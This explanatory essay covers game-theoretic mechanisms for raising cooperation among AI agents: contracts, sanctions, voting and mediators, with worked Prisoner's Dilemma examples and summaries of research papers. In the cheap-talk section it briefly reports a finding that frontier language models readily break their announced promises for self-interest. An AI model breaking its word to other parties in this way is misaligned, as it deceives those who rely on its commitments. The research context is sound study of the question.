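# Contracts, sanctions, voting and mediators as ways to raise cooperation among AI agents

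## Social dilemmas and what it means to change the game

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. A game, in the technical sense used here, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. Fishing crews face a social dilemma when each takes a little more than the stock can bear, and so do housemates who each leave the kitchen for somebody else to clean. In *Social Dilemmas*, a review of the psychological research, Dawes (1980) observed that many thinkers had simply traced society's most pressing problems to such dilemmas, while most had asked how to get people to cooperate.

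The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on a user's behalf and are today mostly built on large language models. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines agents from different providers buying services from one another, sharing resources and dividing up work on platforms whose designers may have little control over the agents' goals. One response is to change those goals. Another is to keep them and change the situation in which the agents interact, by adding a binding contract, a penalty, a vote on the rules or a third party that acts for the agents.

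### Two standard games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns one unit more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. (An action weakly dominates another if it never earns less and earns more in at least one case.) Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each earns 1, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

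In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each act of cooperation therefore adds 1 to welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. Welfare is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does.

The public goods game carries the problem over to larger groups. Each of n players starts with an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a multiplier m, and the players then split it equally, whether or not they paid in. A player's payoff is

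endowment − own contribution + (m / n) × (sum of all contributions).

Each unit a player contributes to the pot returns m/n to that player, where m is the multiplier and n is the group size. If m is below n, the player gets back less than they put in, so contributing nothing is the dominant action. If m is above 1, the group as a whole gains from each contribution. The game is a dilemma when both conditions hold (1 < m < n). If m were below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total payoff, and if m were above n, a selfish player would contribute everything.

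*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models on several dilemmas with and without added mechanisms, uses a public goods game with three players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5. Each contributed unit therefore returns 0.5 to every player. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5; if none do, each keeps 1. If only one player holds out, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1 each. If only one contributes, that player ends with 0.5. The return per unit falls sharply as the group grows, so with thirty players and the same multiplier, a contributor would get back only 0.05 per unit.

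### What self-interested players settle on

In some games, only one player has a dominant action. In the version of the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, an investor chooses whether to put more money into a business and the owner chooses whether to share the returns, again without seeing each other's choice. If the investor invests, each gets 10 when the owner shares, but the investor gets 0 and the owner 20 when the owner keeps everything. If the investor holds back, the investor gets 6 and the owner 2 when the owner shares, and each gets 4 when the owner doesn't. The investor has no dominant action because investing is better only if the owner shares. But the owner earns more by keeping the returns in either case, so an investor who works that out holds back.

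The more general concept is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. In the three-player public goods game, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The only equilibrium in each game is therefore the outcome with the lowest welfare, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models mostly reach that outcome when nothing has been added to the game.

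Adding a mechanism usually adds stages, and Nash equilibrium is too permissive for games with stages. Suppose that after a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player sees what the other did and may give up 1 point to take 3 from the other. Suppose also that both players plan to cooperate, and to punish if the other defects. A player who defects against this plan earns 3 and then loses 3, ending with 0 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. But after a defection, the injured player has 0 and would end with −1 by punishing. A self-interested player would therefore not punish, and a defector who foresees this keeps the 3.

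The threat was empty. Subgame perfect equilibrium is the refinement that rules such threats out, by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Under that test only mutual defection without punishment survives in the example. (For the two base games themselves, which have a single stage, the concepts coincide.)

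### Changing the game or changing the agent

An institutional intervention adds a rule, power or third party that changes the options, payoffs or information in a game but leaves the agents' goals as they are. A value-side intervention changes the agent itself, by prompt or training, and is meant to make it care about others' payoffs or follow a norm. Examples from Tewolde and colleagues include instructing an agent to adopt a prosocial persona and fine-tuning it toward moral decisions. They call their own approach "morality-agnostic" because it is supposed to work on agents that don't care about others.

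The distinction between changing the game and changing the players is older than AI. Dawes listed the solutions people had proposed for social dilemmas, from dictatorship through "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" to appeals to conscience. Dictatorship and agreed coercion change what happens to a person who defects, whereas an appeal to conscience is an attempt to change the person.

The two kinds of intervention can look alike on paper because both can produce a payoff table in which cooperation is the better choice. Suppose training leads each agent to add a fraction w of the other player's payoff to its own. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma still lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point, but the agent now values the 2 points it gives the other player at 2w, so cooperation is dominant when w exceeds one half. Suppose instead that the agents stay selfish and a contract requires anyone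 who defects on a cooperator to transfer 2 points to the cooperator. A lone defector then ends with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperation is again dominant. Training changes what the agents want but still leaves a lone defector with 3 points, whereas the contract reduces the defector's points without changing what the agents want.

Tewolde and colleagues make explicit the convention that a player's payoff stands for everything the player cares about. Without this convention, a payoff table might not describe a dilemma. Farrell and Rabin (1996) remark in *Cheap Talk* that people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as though they want to cooperate if the other player does. With those preferences, they would be playing a different game from the one in their instructions. Human experiments in this field therefore mix the effect of a mechanism with the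 subjects' existing goodwill. CoopEval reduces the ambiguity by telling each model to maximise its own points, though this doesn't guarantee that the model pursues no other goal.

### Promises nobody enforces

The simplest addition to a game is cheap talk, which means messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin judge such messages by two properties. A promise is self-committing if the speaker wants to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

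In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible because talk does not change the payoffs. If the other player believes the promise and cooperates, the player who made it earns 3 by defecting but only 2 by keeping it. That player also wants to be believed whether or not they intend to cooperate, so the promise is not evidence of what they will do. Even a listener who is certain that the other player will cooperate earns more by defecting.

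Talk helps a lot in other games. If two friends want to eat together and have several good restaurants to choose from, one of them only has to name a place. The stag hunt is one of the harder cases in between. Two hunters get 9 each if both go for the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split, the one who hunts rabbits gets 8 and the one who hunts the stag gets nothing. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing but not self-signalling, because even a hunter who has decided on rabbits wants the other to go for the stag, which raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but still suspected that talk would help quite a bit.

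Experiments with language models give some support to this division. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models drew on a limited supply, and a round failed if their combined requests exceeded it. Under the most competitive conditions, conversation raised the pairs' joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, and the share of rounds that stayed within the supply from 21.8% to 69.5%. Both agents lose when they overdraw, so each has a reason to listen. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses a setting less favorable to cooperation: six one-shot games in which each model is assigned a public announcement and then privately picks an action, with no penalty for breaking its word. The paper concludes that frontier models easily break such promises out of self-interest. Assigning the announcements isolates the decision to deviate, but a model may be less likely to keep a promise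 it did not make. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends the work to repeated games in which the agents make their own promises.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its literature review that reputation, repeated dealings and a reliable record can all make talk credible. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a prisoner who tells the other, "if you fink on me, I'll kill you," and is believed. The threat changes the game because finking now carries a consequence.

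For the same reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude two mechanisms related to cheap talk. The first lets a player publicly commit to a strategy in advance, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma player 2 still earns more by defecting, whatever player 1 has committed to. The second is a third party that recommends actions to the players, but they can ignore the advice, and defection remains dominant.

### Two conditions and some awkward cases

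In mechanism design, economists also use the word "mechanism" to mean an entire game that a planner designs for a purpose, such as an auction. Tewolde and colleagues instead add mechanisms to an existing game, under two conditions. Players must still be able to act as they would in the base game, and the mechanism must not create new payoff in the system.

Each condition rules out a trivial solution. Without the first, a designer could delete the option to defect. Without the second, an outside sponsor could end the Prisoner's Dilemma by paying 2 to everyone who cooperates, which more than covers the cost of 1. "Institutional intervention" is a wider term that includes an authority blocking defection outright or subsidising cooperation from outside. Both change the game, but neither would count as a cooperation mechanism in CoopEval.

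Punishment fits the conditions less well than a contract does. It meets the second condition because it creates no payoff, but it destroys some. In the earlier example, a player gives up 1 unit to take 3 from another, which destroys 4 units, as much as two cooperating players earn together. A mechanism can therefore raise the rate of cooperation and lower welfare, so experiments on punishment need to report both. As for the first condition, a player threatened with punishment can still defect, but the result of defecting changes. A player can turn down a contract and return to the base game with its payoffs intact, but cannot turn down punishment, and a voter on the losing side has to follow the winning rule. The first condition therefore protects a player's options but hardly addresses consent.

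The other awkward case is specific to language models, which receive their goals and the rules of the game in the same stream of text. Suppose an operator states in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that all agents must contribute to the pot, but nothing happens to an agent that doesn't. The options and payoffs are unchanged. In a coordination game, such a line might still help by giving each agent a reason to expect the same choice from the others. In the public goods game, it cannot change a selfish agent's best choice. If contributions rise anyway, the models have followed a norm, and the prompt has worked as a value-side intervention even though it was worded as a rule.

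If a prompt describes a fine that the system actually collects, it informs the agents of a change in their payoffs. If nobody collects the fine, the prompt may still work for as long as the agents believe it. To find out whether the institution itself raised cooperation, an experimenter has to check what happens to an agent that disobeys.

### What each mechanism alters

A contract changes payoffs directly. Once the players accept it, it transfers payoff between them depending on what they do, without changing the total. Tewolde gives the example of flatmates who agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning service.

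Punishment alters what happens after the first stage and leaves that stage's payoffs unchanged. In peer punishment, another player delivers the penalty and gives up some of its own payoff to do so, which means the threat may be empty. A central sanction comes from an authority outside the game, so its force does not depend on a player's willingness to accept that loss.

Mediators change who acts by letting a player delegate its decision to a third party with a published plan. The mediator then chooses the player's move based on who else has delegated. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Unlike a third party that only recommends moves, the mediator makes the move itself. Tewolde compares this to drivers who let a navigation system choose their route.

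Voting lets the players choose the rules. A vote to fine free riders changes nobody's payoff until someone collects the fine, and a vote for a rule with no consequence leaves payoffs unchanged, as cheap talk does. Because voting needs something else to enforce the chosen rule, it combines readily with the other mechanisms. In CoopEval, each model drafts a contract or a mediator's plan, the models mark every draft they approve of, and they play under the draft with the most approvals, with ties broken at random.

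## Binding contracts: how agreed payments change the equilibrium

Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sign a contract before they move, under which a player who defects pays t points to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel, and if both cooperate, neither owes anything. The contract therefore changes the payoffs only when exactly one player defects. The defector's payoff then falls from 3 to 3 − t, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to t.

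Against a cooperator, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is better in both cases when t is above 1, so any such t makes it strictly dominant. With t = 1.5 the table becomes:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

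Welfare in each cell is the same as before. The threshold is 1 because a player gains 1 by defecting in the base game. A fine of 50 would work just as well between players who never make mistakes, since they would never pay it.

Self-interested players also have a reason to sign. If both sign, they cooperate and get 2 each, whereas if either refuses, they play the base game and get 1 each. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduces its general theory of contracts among learning agents with this example, except that it subtracts 3 from every payoff.

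### Proposal, signature and play

The theory covers Markov games, which move through a series of states. In each state all agents act at once, and their actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. An agent's payoff is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The theory assumes the game is fully observed, so every agent sees the current state.

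Contracting adds two stages before play begins. First, one agent proposes a contract from a given set. The contract specifies the reward transfers between agents for every state and every combination of actions, and it may include a signing payment due on acceptance. The transfers always sum to zero. Then all the agents accept or refuse. If everyone accepts, they play the game with the transfers added to their rewards. If any agent refuses, they play the base game.

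An agent under contract can still take any action, and no action breaks the contract, because an agent that defects and pays has done what the contract requires.

Christoffersen and colleagues contrast this with contracts that bind an agent to an action. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. No selfish agent would sign a contract that only commits it to clean while the others eat, but it might well sign if the others pay it for each piece of waste it removes.

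### Why the proposer wants the largest total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the contracting game maximises welfare if the set of possible contracts includes every contract with transfers of up to R/(1 − γ). Here R is the largest reward an agent can earn in one step, and γ is the discount factor. This limit equals the discounted value of earning R at every step forever.

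The argument runs backward from the last stage. Take a plan of play that maximises welfare, and a contract that transfers nothing while everyone follows the plan but charges R/(1 − γ) to any agent that departs from it. Under this contract, each agent does best to follow the plan. One stage earlier, agent j compares signing with V_j, the payoff it would get if the contract fell through, and refuses anything less. The proposer can therefore keep at most

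W* − (sum of V_j over all the other agents),

where W* is the highest welfare the game allows. The V_j do not depend on the contract on offer. The proposer has to leave the others a fixed amount and keeps the rest, so any loss of welfare would come out of its own share.

A proposer that takes this maximum leaves the other agents indifferent between signing and refusing. If they refused, the proposer could get them to sign by adding a small bonus, but an even smaller bonus would always work too and leave the proposer with more. It would therefore have no best offer. Since an equilibrium requires one, the other agents must sign in equilibrium.

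In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W* is 4 and player 2 gets 1 without a contract, so player 1, as the proposer, can keep 3. It offers a contract with the fine of 1.5 and a signing payment of 1 from player 2. Both cooperate, and player 1 ends with 3 and player 2 with 1, so the whole gain from the contract goes to player 1. Without the signing payment, welfare would be the same and split equally, but a self-interested proposer has no reason to offer that contract.

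Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the unfairness and suggest limiting the transfers that a contract may include, though this could reduce welfare. In this example it would not, because player 1 would propose the symmetric fine if it were the only term on offer, and both would get 2. Having agents take turns proposing might also reduce the unfairness, but the theorem holds under repeated proposals only if the same agent makes them all. If agents take turns, an early proposer can use its contract to steer the game toward a state in which it would lose little by refusing the next agent's offer. It can then demand more, and the steering itself may reduce welfare.

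### Experiments with learning agents

The theorem assumes that agents can work out what every contract would lead to. To test whether agents could learn this, Christoffersen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. The agents were small neural networks that learned each game from scratch, an older kind of agent than today's language-model agents. They played in groups of two, four or eight.

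In each of five environments, the contract had a fixed form, and the proposer chose only the payment rate.

| Environment | The dilemma | What the contract charged or paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A version for any number of players | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Investments grow by 20% and everyone shares the result | An agent pays for the part it did not invest |
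| Harvest | Apples regrow faster near other apples, so agents strip patches bare | An agent pays for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby |
| Cleanup | Cleaning the river lets apples grow but earns nothing | The other agents pay for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance that loses 100 points per step, against 1 for each car | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

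The experiments compared contracting with separate training, in which each agent maximised its own reward; joint training, in which one central controller chose everyone's actions to maximise welfare; and gifting, which lets an agent give some of its reward to another at any step. Gifting cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game, because agents do not commit to giving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can give only after both have moved, so a selfish player gains nothing by doing so.

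In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting with a standard learning algorithm reached the best possible welfare at all three group sizes, far above separate training and gifting. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, the same algorithm fell behind.

Christoffersen and colleagues say the likely cause is the order in which the agents learn. A contract's value depends on the behaviour it produces, and early in training the agents have not yet learned to respond to it. If the proposer tries a good payment for cleaning before any agent knows how to clean, the contract looks worthless. The proposer then moves on to other contracts, and the agents get little practice under the good one.

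Their remedy, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), splits training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, the program draws contracts at random, so the agents practise under all of them and learn what each is worth. It then fixes how the agents play and trains only their choices to propose, accept and refuse contracts. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA at least matched joint training in almost every case and often did much better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the grid was large enough for the agents to avoid interfering with each other. In the public goods game, MOCA did worse than the plain algorithm because investing everything is easy to learn, so the agents' early estimates of a contract's value were already reliable.

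Where contracting outperformed joint training, the central controller had failed to find the true optimum, since no contract can beat it. The number of joint actions the controller must search grows exponentially with the number of agents. The researchers also built knowledge of the game into the form of each contract, such as the fact that an apple with fewer than four neighbours is the one to protect. MOCA relaxed the veto by counting the acceptance of only two randomly drawn agents in the second phase, even in groups of eight. The contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma had no signing payment, so the experiment could not produce the split of 3 to 1.

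### Learning the terms with an outside payer

Having to design contracts by hand was the main obstacle to tackling larger problems. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) had the program learn the terms itself. They used the set-up of principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party pays another to act on its behalf. The principal is outside the group, and at each step it offers payments that depend on what happens. These payments cannot be negative, so the principal can reward agents but not fine them.

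With a single agent, the method alternates between finding the agent's best response to fixed offers from the principal and finding the principal's best offers given fixed responses from the agent. In a game of T steps, this reaches a subgame perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The last step settles first, since nothing comes after it, and each later round settles at least one more step, working backward. The method therefore performs backward induction without being explicitly programmed to.

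With several agents, the same offers may allow more than one equilibrium, and independent learners may not settle on the one the principal wants. Ivanov and colleagues therefore required that following the principal's recommendation be best for each agent whatever the others do. The principal looked for the lowest payments that met this requirement and achieved the highest welfare.

They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. During training, the principal reached the welfare of fully cooperative agents while paying out just over 30% of that welfare. New agents then trained under its offers reached nearly the same welfare and followed its recommendations in roughly 80% to 90% of states.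 A cruder scheme that paid the agents a constant share of welfare did much worse on the same budget, paying too much in some states and too little in others. The researchers modelled that scheme on the earlier work on contracts, but they did not rerun MOCA itself.

During training, the principal had the advantage of seeing how much the agents expected to earn from each action. It also brings its own money, which CoopEval's conditions rule out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a principal that cannot fine defectors has to pay each cooperator at least 1 point, for a total of at least 2 points per game. The players' own contract secures cooperation with a fine for defecting, which nobody pays when both cooperate.

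### What a contract must observe and transfer

Fining an agent for defecting requires knowing which agent defected. In the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, the contract can depend on every agent's action. They show that it can depend on the sequence of states instead, if each agent's departure from the plan leads to states that nothing else could have produced. In many situations, the states give less information. For example, a dirty river shows that somebody failed to clean it, but perhaps not who.

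When the principal can't observe the agent's action, a contract can still pay for results, but the required payment rises as results become a noisier signal of effort. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the probability of the good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9. In a single step, a payment b for the good outcome makes effort worthwhile if 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. At b = 1, the principal pays 0.9 on average for effort that costs the agent 0.8. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the minimum b would be 2 and the average payment 1.4.

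The parties also have to describe in advance what they are paying for, and no list of terms covers everything. Language models can write terms in ordinary words, which allows more kinds of contracts, but someone still has to decide what the words cover.

Contracts also require a way to transfer payoff from one agent to another. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the program added each transfer directly to the reward on which an agent trained. Ivanov and colleagues object that changing rewards in this way usually requires control over every agent's training, which is unrealistic when agents have different owners. Such agents would have to pay each other in something they both value, such as money, and would need enough of it to make the payments. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Christoffersen and colleagues used, the fine in their proof is 100 times the largest reward an agent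 can earn in one step. An agent that defects early in the game could not pay this fine from its earnings, so agents would need to make a deposit in advance for the threat to be credible.

### Promises that the recipient cannot refuse

Both players in the opening example want to sign, so neither uses the right to refuse. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies what happens without that right. In its model, all players simultaneously announce binding promises of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much", and then play the game. A promise takes effect without anyone accepting it, so these are side payments without a contract in the sense used here.

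The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain without cost will agree on an efficient outcome. One test of this argument uses a small public goods game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of two players can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0.

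Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as holding out whatever the other does, and the dilemma seems to be over. But player 1 can do better with a different promise. Let player 2's promise stand, and let player 1 offer instead to pay player 2 a little over 1, say 1.1, for every unit that *either* of them contributes. The payoffs become:

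| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Player 1 holds out** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 has made contributing unattractive to itself, so it now doesn't contribute, whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best reply is to contribute, for a gain of 0.1. Player 1 gets 2.9, compared with 2 under the cooperative promises, but welfare falls from 4 to 3.

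Either player could use this trick, and each could secure almost 3 if the other promised nothing. Welfare never exceeds 4, so they can't both get 3, and no definite pair of promises is stable. Jackson and Wilkie show that in every equilibrium the players randomise over promises, and that these equilibria are inefficient. The journal version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), emphasises that efficiency can fail even when everyone has complete information and contracting costs nothing.

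This failure depends on the payoffs and does not occur in every Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, a player who wants to defect while the other cooperates must pay the other a little over 1 to cooperate. That leaves the defector just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay 1 for defecting on a cooperator (the fine from the opening example with t = 1), neither can gain by promising something else, and mutual cooperation passes Jackson and Wilkie's test. Their game differs because the first contribution costs the contributor only 1 on balance, since the contributor also enjoys the good, while the second costs 2. Paying the other player for one contribution is therefore cheap compared with having both contribute.

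Unilateral promises can even spoil a game that already has a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2, the highest total available. If only player 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. Now suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 does not. Swerving alone would then leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than crashing. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve. The promise changes the payoffs from 1 and 2 to 2 and 0, and player 1 never pays the 20. Requiring players to deposit what they promise would prevent this only if player 1 didn't have the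 money.

### Vetoes and small steps

Jackson and Wilkie expected other institutions to emerge where promises fail, including restrictions on the contracts that players may offer. The timing of offers makes some difference. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that making offers in turn allows more efficiency, in one particular sense, than making them simultaneously. Geffner and colleagues consider two stronger changes.

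The first is a veto, in which each player votes on whether to keep the promises after they are made, and one vote against cancels them all. Players can then sustain any division of the maximum welfare that leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the base game. They agree on which promises to make, and if anyone promises something else, all players vote to cancel and return to the old equilibrium. Since one vote is enough to cancel, no player can change the result by switching their vote. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it lets players annul each other's binding commitments. This objection is weaker on a platform that enforces the payments itself, which could refuse to enforce any promise the recipient hasn't signed.

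The paper's own proposal does not include the power to cancel. Players make promises over many rounds, and in each round a player can add at most a small amount δ to what it will pay in any given outcome. Players may also promise to destroy payoff instead of transferring it. After each round, everyone votes on whether to continue. Promises already made stay binding whatever the result. A single vote to stop ends the process, and the players then play the game with those promises in place.

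One of their examples has two actions, A and B. If both players choose A, each gets 0, and if their choices differ, each gets −2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3, so total welfare is highest but player 2 is worse off than if both chose A. Promises are capped at 1 point per round, so player 1 promises player 2 one more point for the outcome B, B in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs there to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this schedule, both stop making promises and play A. The cap makes this threat credible because a player who switches from A to B alone loses 2 points, which is more than a single round of promises can make up.

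The general theorem starts from a Nash equilibrium of the base game that survives small changes in the payoffs, as most do. For any division of the maximum welfare that gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, there is a cap δ under which a subgame perfect equilibrium produces that division. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks, which matters less for software than for human negotiators.

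For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers every split of the 4 points that gives both players more than 1, such as 2 each or 2.9 to 1.1. Geffner and colleagues say that players may not reach these equilibria, and they suggest a default, such as equal division of the gains, for players who have not agreed on a split. Their result is weaker in this respect than that of Christoffersen and colleagues, which covers every subgame perfect equilibrium. Under a small cap, it is also an equilibrium for both players to promise nothing, stop after the first round and defect. A single self-interested proposer chooses an efficient contract and keeps all the gains. Players without such a proposer can share the gains more evenly, but they first have to coordinate on a split.

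## Mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them

Contracts move payoff between players, so the players need something to pay with. A mediator can bring about cooperation without any payment, by making the moves of the players who delegate to it. The usual definition comes from *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009). The mediator publishes a plan that specifies the actions it will take for every possible group of delegators. The plan may involve chance, such as a coin toss to decide which of two delegators gets the better role. Nobody has to delegate, and the mediator has no power over players who don't.

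The mediators in this section act for the agents who delegate to them. A mediator in the everyday sense, such as a diplomat who carries proposals between governments, may help the parties find an agreement but leaves them to act for themselves. Players also act for themselves when they receive advice from a correlation device, which draws a combination of actions at random and privately sends each player their part. They follow the advice only if doing so is best for them when the others follow. A central planner, by contrast, chooses everyone's actions and can reach any outcome, but nobody can refuse. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, place the mediator between central planning and anarchy, their term for the base game without intervention.

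### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a lone delegator. Each player now has three options:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

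If player 2 does not delegate, player 1 gets the same from delegating as from defecting, because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. If player 2 delegates, player 1 gets 2 from delegating and 1 from defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting. It strictly dominates cooperating directly, because it gives player 1 more whatever player 2 does.

Delegation by both players is a Nash equilibrium and gives the highest welfare. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating while the other keeps defecting gets a payoff of 1, the same as before.

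This second equilibrium is fragile. If player 1 thinks player 2 will delegate with probability p, delegating earns p more on average than defecting, however small p is. Delegating also carries no risk, unlike hunting the stag in the stag hunt.

### Mediated equilibrium

A minimal mediator lets a player send only one message, which is that the player delegates to it. A mediated equilibrium is a plan under which it is a Nash equilibrium for every player to delegate. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) reports that Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a minimal mediator can implement any mediated equilibrium, so richer messages are not needed for this. They also showed that a symmetric game, in which all players have the same options and payoffs, always has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible welfare.

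If all n players delegate, the mediator picks the actions with the highest total payoff W* and assigns the roles at random, so each player expects W*/n. If one player refuses, the mediator has the others play a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the base game, in which everyone uses the same strategy. Every finite symmetric game has such an equilibrium, though the players may have to randomise. The refuser can then earn at most the equilibrium payoff. All players earn the same in that equilibrium, so this payoff is at most W*/n. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the refuser gets 1 and W*/n is 2.

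The argument so far covers only deviations by one player at a time. In a strong equilibrium, no group of one or more players can change their strategies together so that every member benefits. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation, and either would gain by defecting alone from mutual cooperation. With the mediator, delegation by both players is a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives both more than 2. Tennenholtz calls this a strong mediated equilibrium in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*.

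Strong mediated equilibria are harder to guarantee. According to Tennenholtz, a symmetric game has one with the highest welfare if it is balanced, meaning the total payoff can be divided so that no group could secure more for itself by acting separately. If the plan only has to withstand groups of up to k players, such an equilibrium exists whenever the number of players is a multiple of k! (the product of the numbers from 1 to k). An even number of players is therefore enough for pairs, a multiple of 6 for groups of up to three, and a multiple of 120 for groups of up to five. With other numbers of players, whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the game.

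### Conditional commitments without a third party

Two players can get the same effect if each appoints their own representative. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues that led to a 2010 article, uses divorce as an example. Each spouse can handle the dispute in person, hire a tough lawyer who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible lawyer who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer weakly dominates the other options for the same reason that delegating does above.

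The lawyers respond to each other's type, which they know in advance, and not to each other's action. Commitments that depend on the other player's action can contradict each other. For example, if one player commits to copying the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend only on the other player's commitment.

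The commitment folk theorem covers any finite game between two players who know all the payoffs. Each such game has a set of conditional commitments that allows every outcome giving both players at least their minmax payoff to be reached in a Nash equilibrium. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. Outcomes include lotteries over combinations of actions. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can still play the base game directly.

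In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minmax payoff is 1, so the theorem implies that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. So can a lottery in which both players cooperate half the time and player 1 defects on a cooperating player 2 the other half. Player 1 then expects 2.5 and player 2 expects 1, for a total of 3.5. Splitting the payoff unequally this way lowers the total, whereas a contract can divide the full 4 points. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows which outcomes conditional commitments make possible, but not what players will do.

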